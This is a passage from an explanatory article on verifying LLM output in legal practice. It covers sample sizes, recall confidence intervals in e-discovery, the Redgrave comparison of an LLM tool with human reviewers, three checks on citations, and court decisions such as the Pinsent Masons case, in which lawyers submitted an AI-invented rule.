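One error in the sample raises the required sample size by more than half, so a 1% limit on the error rate needs about 475 outputs instead of 300. The sample must also consist of outputs where the mistake could occur. If only half of a firm's contracts have a termination clause, the firm needs about 300 contracts to test 150 clauses.

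Few firms could check the 3,000 filings needed to show by sampling that a model's error rate is below 0.1%. When mistakes are serious enough to require a limit that low, someone has to check every output. An agency that acts on what a model flags without a lawyer reading it also needs a strict limit on false positives.

### Checks for each task

Once the tool is in use, some checks are quick enough to do on every output. Others take as long as doing the work by hand, so they are practical only on a random sample.

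| Task | On every output | On a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A program confirms that the label is on the permitted list; a lawyer decides the texts marked "unclear" | A lawyer labels the text before seeing the model's label, with extra texts from rare categories |
| Extraction | A program confirms that the quoted passage is in the document; a lawyer reads the passage | A lawyer reads whole documents, including those where the model found nothing |
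| Summarisation | A lawyer checks the outcome, parties, dates and sums against the source | A lawyer lists the points that a summary needs, then reads the model's version |
| Question answering | A lawyer opens every cited authority | A second lawyer researches the question from scratch |

A program should choose the sample, because lawyers who pick the outputs that look doubtful will leave out the convincing errors. The sample can also build up gradually. A team that fully reviews 25 summaries a month will have 300 after a year, enough to support a 1% limit on the rate of serious errors if none of the summaries has one and neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

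### Sampling for missed documents

The table's check for extraction is the hardest to carry out, because a missed item could be in any of the documents the model set aside. Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years in electronic discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit searches its emails and files for documents the other side has requested. US courts have accepted software for this work since about 2012, and the methods for estimating what the software missed also apply to LLMs.

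Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that lawyers who check only the flagged documents, however many they read, cannot put any useful limit on how many relevant documents the model missed. The lawyers' labels would be the same even if every unflagged document were relevant.

Suppose a model searches 10,000 contracts for exclusivity clauses and flags 1,000. Lawyers read all 1,000 and confirm 950, so precision is 95%. They then draw 300 at random from the other 9,000 and find 3 that the model should have flagged.

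estimated misses = 9,000 × 3 / 300 = 90

estimated recall = 950 / (950 + 90) = 91%

But three is a small number, and another sample of 300 might easily have contained one miss or six. The exact 95% interval for 3 out of 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 19 and 260 missed contracts. Recall could therefore be from about 78% (950 / 1,210) to 98% (950 / 969).

This interval is wider than that of an opinion poll, where a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about six points. The margin for recall is wider here because each miss in the sample represents 30 contracts in the pile. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for implying that recall estimates have the same margin as the sample. A sample four times as large, with 12 misses, would narrow the interval to about 86% to 95%.

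If the sample of 300 had contained no misses, the simple estimate of recall would be 100%, but by the rule of three, up to 1% of the 9,000 contracts, or 90, could still be misses. The sample would therefore show only that recall was probably at least 91%. Showing that there were fewer than 30 misses would take a sample of about 900 with no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other design can do much better.

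*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example of how a small sample can mislead. A search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents and leaves the other 3,000 among 100,000 unretrieved documents, so its true recall is 25%. A sample of 100 unretrieved documents has about a 5% chance of containing no relevant ones, and the estimated recall would then be 100%. Webber notes that people who check their own work have an incentive to draw a small sample, since it is less likely to include a missed document. Fixing the sample size in advance and reporting the confidence interval removes most of this incentive.

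Webber compared several ways of calculating the interval and recommends a Bayesian one, which simulates many possible numbers of relevant documents in each pile. For the contracts, it gives an interval of roughly 80% to 97%. It is particularly useful when lawyers have sampled the flagged pile instead of reading all of it.

Recall can also be poor despite a low rate of misses when relevant documents are rare. If 1% of a collection is relevant and missed documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could be as low as 50%.

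#### Documents that reviewers reject

Much of the older software uses active learning. It ranks the documents, people read those at the top and mark them relevant or not, and the software learns from their decisions and reranks the rest. The team stops when few relevant documents are turning up, then usually takes an elusion sample, which is a sample of the documents nobody has read.

An elusion sample cannot detect relevant documents that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of e-discovery specialists, gives this hypothetical example:

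| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, recall is 250,000 / 330,000 = 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 / 605,000 = 37%.

Reviewers would be extremely careless if 40% of the documents they marked irrelevant were in fact relevant. The article's author also advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on defendants. But the article cites a 2024 study by O'Halloran and colleagues, which used real documents and found five instances in which the elusion method overestimated recall by 16 to 36 points. In April 2025, the judge in a US lawsuit over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to leave some reviewed documents out of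 the check. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), the judge was concerned about "opaque and potentially unreliable" results and ordered a sample from the full set.

The same gap can appear when lawyers review what an LLM finds. In the contracts example, the lawyers rejected 50 of the 1,000 contracts the LLM flagged, and a second lawyer should review those 50 as well.

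Losses also compound when a search has several stages. ACEDS gives the example of a keyword search that keeps 50% of the relevant documents, followed by software that finds 70% of those, for an overall recall of 35%. Research tools that fetch sources before answering have the same weakness, since the model cannot cite a passage that the search did not return.

#### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, the US law firm Redgrave published a comparison of an LLM tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, with 24 reviewers using active learning. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, says the test required real legal judgment. The 45,004 documents came from a public archive on the opioid industry, and a document counted as relevant only if it concerned compliance with US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and considered 73 relevant.

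| | LLM tool | Reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Working hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The active-learning software's elusion sample had indicated 100% recall. The difference between that and 64% came almost entirely from the reviewers. The figures in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) imply that the software showed them 71 of the 73 relevant documents and that they rejected 24 of those.

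Cormack and Grossman argue that the two recall figures are not comparable. Redgrave counted everything the LLM flagged, but counted the older software's finds only if the reviewers also accepted them. If the LLM's finds are also counted only when the same reviewers accepted them, its recall falls to 59.5%. If everything the older software surfaced is counted, that software's recall rises to 97%, though reaching that figure required reading about 34,000 documents. A method that Cormack and Grossman had developed earlier, trained on 2,000 labelled documents, did about as well as the LLM. They have an interest in that result, but their objection to the recall comparison is correct and does not depend on it.

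They also don't accept that every rejected document was a mistake. The expert and the reviewers agreed on only about a third of the documents that either considered relevant, which is within the usual range for professional reviewers. Results from one matter, one expert and one set of confidential prompts can't establish how the LLM tool would perform elsewhere, especially because the opioid litigation was so widely reported.

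#### How much recall is enough

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues that missed documents seldom matter much. It estimates that, even at 50% recall, the missed documents have less than a 5% chance of containing a topic absent from those found. This is plausible for emails, many of which repeat the same facts, but it applies poorly to contracts, where each missed exclusivity clause binds the client separately.

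Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no US authority that had declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are relevant. A firm that uses it this way should therefore keep its prompts, sample sizes and results in case the other side challenges the search.

### When the model or prompt changes

A new model or prompt needs to be tested again, sometimes on new documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the same labels cannot be used both to improve a system and to certify it. If lawyers rewrite a prompt to catch six clauses the model missed, then rerun the test on the same contracts, a better score may only mean that the new prompt handles those six.

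The simplest precaution is to split the test set in two, use one half to improve the prompt, and leave the other half untouched until the prompt is final. If the system fails on the second half, the firm can use that half to improve the prompt further, but it then needs new documents to test the revised version.

After a vendor's update, a firm can rerun its old test set if the vendor has never had access to the firm's labels. Comparing the old and new outputs document by document shows which answers have changed, even if the overall score hasn't.

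### Three checks on a citation

A citation in a brief or memo can fail in three ways. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains which of them software can catch. The guide comes from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs the CourtListener database.

A program can check whether a cited authority exists. CourtListener's free Citation Lookup finds the case for one citation at a time, and a version for developers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Someone still has to look at each citation the program can't find, because it may contain a typo or refer to a case outside the database. For the citations it does find, they should also compare the case names, since an invented name can come with the volume and page number of a real but unrelated case.

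*Is it still good law?* A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case, can do part of this check. A lawyer still has to read the later decision to see whether it overruled the point in question or a different one. The reliable citators require a paid subscription, though the Free Law Project is testing a free one.

According to Hicks, checking whether a case supports the claim it is cited for takes a careful read of the case. A model can help by pointing to the passage it used, but that passage may summarize the losing side's argument, or the next paragraph may contain an exception.

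A brief can pass all three checks and still harm the client. Hicks cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings, mistakes that only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

Statutes need the same three checks. A case lookup tool won't catch an invented section, so the lawyer has to open the official text.

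### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database's own page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Hicks reports that the count had passed 2,000 by mid-November. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

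These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The database mostly covers cases where a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so it leaves out fabrications that judges and opponents failed to notice. Some of the growth may also come from older decisions that Charlotin found later.

#### A rule that passed three lawyers

In the English case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), three lawyers at Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, missed a false quotation. The judge, Mullen, used 59 pages of the firm's AI chats to set out what happened.

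The firm had asked the court to transfer a group of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another and to release the outgoing practitioner from liability. In March 2026, the judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. A junior solicitor entered the question into an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program's output cited rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules as expressly giving the court this power, and included wording for the rule. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply when an administrator is being replaced.

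The program's replies repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The solicitor apparently did not check it, and emailed the invented text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but assumed the solicitor had now found one.

A draft letter to the court containing an invented quotation went to the senior associate and the partner shortly after noon on 30 March. The partner assumed the quotation was genuine and replied at 1.10pm that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had checked it. Before sending it, the solicitor removed the quotation marks but left the invented text in italics after the words "provides as follows".

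The judge looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. When the solicitor pasted the real rule into the program, its reply stated that the quoted wording did not exist and advised admitting this to the court. The solicitor instead used the program to draft a letter describing the wording as a summary of several provisions. The senior associate approved this second letter, and the partner did not see it.

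Mullen held that both letters were misleading, but accepted that the two senior lawyers had not intended to mislead the court. The judge made no final findings about the solicitor, who had not given evidence. The firm referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Mullen said that a frank explanation and an apology after the first letter might have ended the matter. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first made the problem widely known, had similarly stood by their invented cases when challenged, and the court fined them and their firm $5,000.

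Pinsent Masons already had a policy that required users to fact-check every output and supervisors to check the accuracy of work produced with AI. A firm could make such a policy harder to overlook by having the drafter attach the official text of each authority, initialed by whoever opened it. The supervisor could then compare each quotation with the official text.

### The duty to verify

Mullen relied on *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court decision on lawyers who had put false material before the courts. The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Under the SRA's code, solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them and must not mislead the court.

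The rules for England and Wales may soon become more specific. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that parties declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The Council wants a new practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*). Its recommendations also deal with people who represent themselves (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026). These are still proposals, and declaring AI use doesn't show that anyone checked the result.

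In the United States, the duty to check comes partly from general rules and partly from new ones on AI. Rule 26(g) of the federal civil rules requires lawyers to make a reasonable check of the documents they disclose. Cameron argues that a recall figure reported by the software does not meet that duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This clearly covers the first of the three citation checks. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers the other two, but a careful lawyer would do all three. Arnold & Porter say that a supervising attorney needs a practical understanding of how the tool works and where it fails.

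### Whether lawyers notice the errors

All of these duties assume that a lawyer who reviews a draft will notice its errors. The Pinsent Masons case shows that several reviews can fail together when each reviewer relies on another, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

In a small experiment in the Redgrave study, after the expert had finished the blind review, the researchers showed him the LLM's reasoning for 151 documents that he had marked as not relevant. He changed his mind about 10 and moved another 6 to "borderline". The researchers concluded that the LLM had caught relevant documents he had missed.

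Cameron points out that the LLM's reasoning may have been persuasive rather than right. No second expert reviewed the changes, and the researchers did not test whether the LLM's reasoning could also lead the expert to abandon correct decisions. Some or all of the 16 changes could still be genuine corrections. Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the model's, so that a third person can review any changes.

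A firm can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors in drafts, with safeguards to remove them before anything leaves the office. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. If 10 in 100 drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer with an 80% catch rate would miss two of them on average. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce this to an average of 0.4, but only by working independently of the first, and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons did not work independently.

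### Whether checking costs more than it saves

A model saves time only if running it, checking its output and correcting the mistakes take less time than doing the work by hand. Whether it does depends heavily on the task.

Searching large collections is the most favourable case. In the contracts example, lawyers read 1,300 contracts instead of 10,000. The sample of 300 would also give about the same precision for a pile of 90,000 as for one of 9,000, so the sample hardly needs to grow with the collection.

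Redgrave's comparison of 18 hours with 1,123 makes the saving look larger than it would often be in practice. The published recall and precision imply that the LLM flagged about 10,000 documents, about 7,000 of which the expert would have considered irrelevant. The study's reviewers read 31 to 40 documents an hour, depending on which documents the 1,123 hours cover, so reading everything the LLM flagged would have taken them another 250 to 330 hours. The total would still be less than a third of the reviewers' original 1,123 hours, but the reviewers might also have rejected many of the relevant documents.

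Reviewing and correcting a model's draft can take more time than the draft saves, as seems to have happened with BART's summaries of civil rights cases. Current models write far better drafts, but a reviewer still has to know the source well enough to notice what the draft leaves out.

Legal research is somewhere in between. The lawyers in Vals AI's 2025 study spent about 23 minutes on each question. If a model's answer cites eight authorities and a lawyer needs three minutes to read the relevant part of each, checking takes 24 minutes and saves no time, though the answer may still be more complete than the lawyer's own. If a harder question would take a lawyer a day, an hour of checking still saves most of that day. In the LexisNexis survey, only 9% of respondents worried that AI would give them more work to review.
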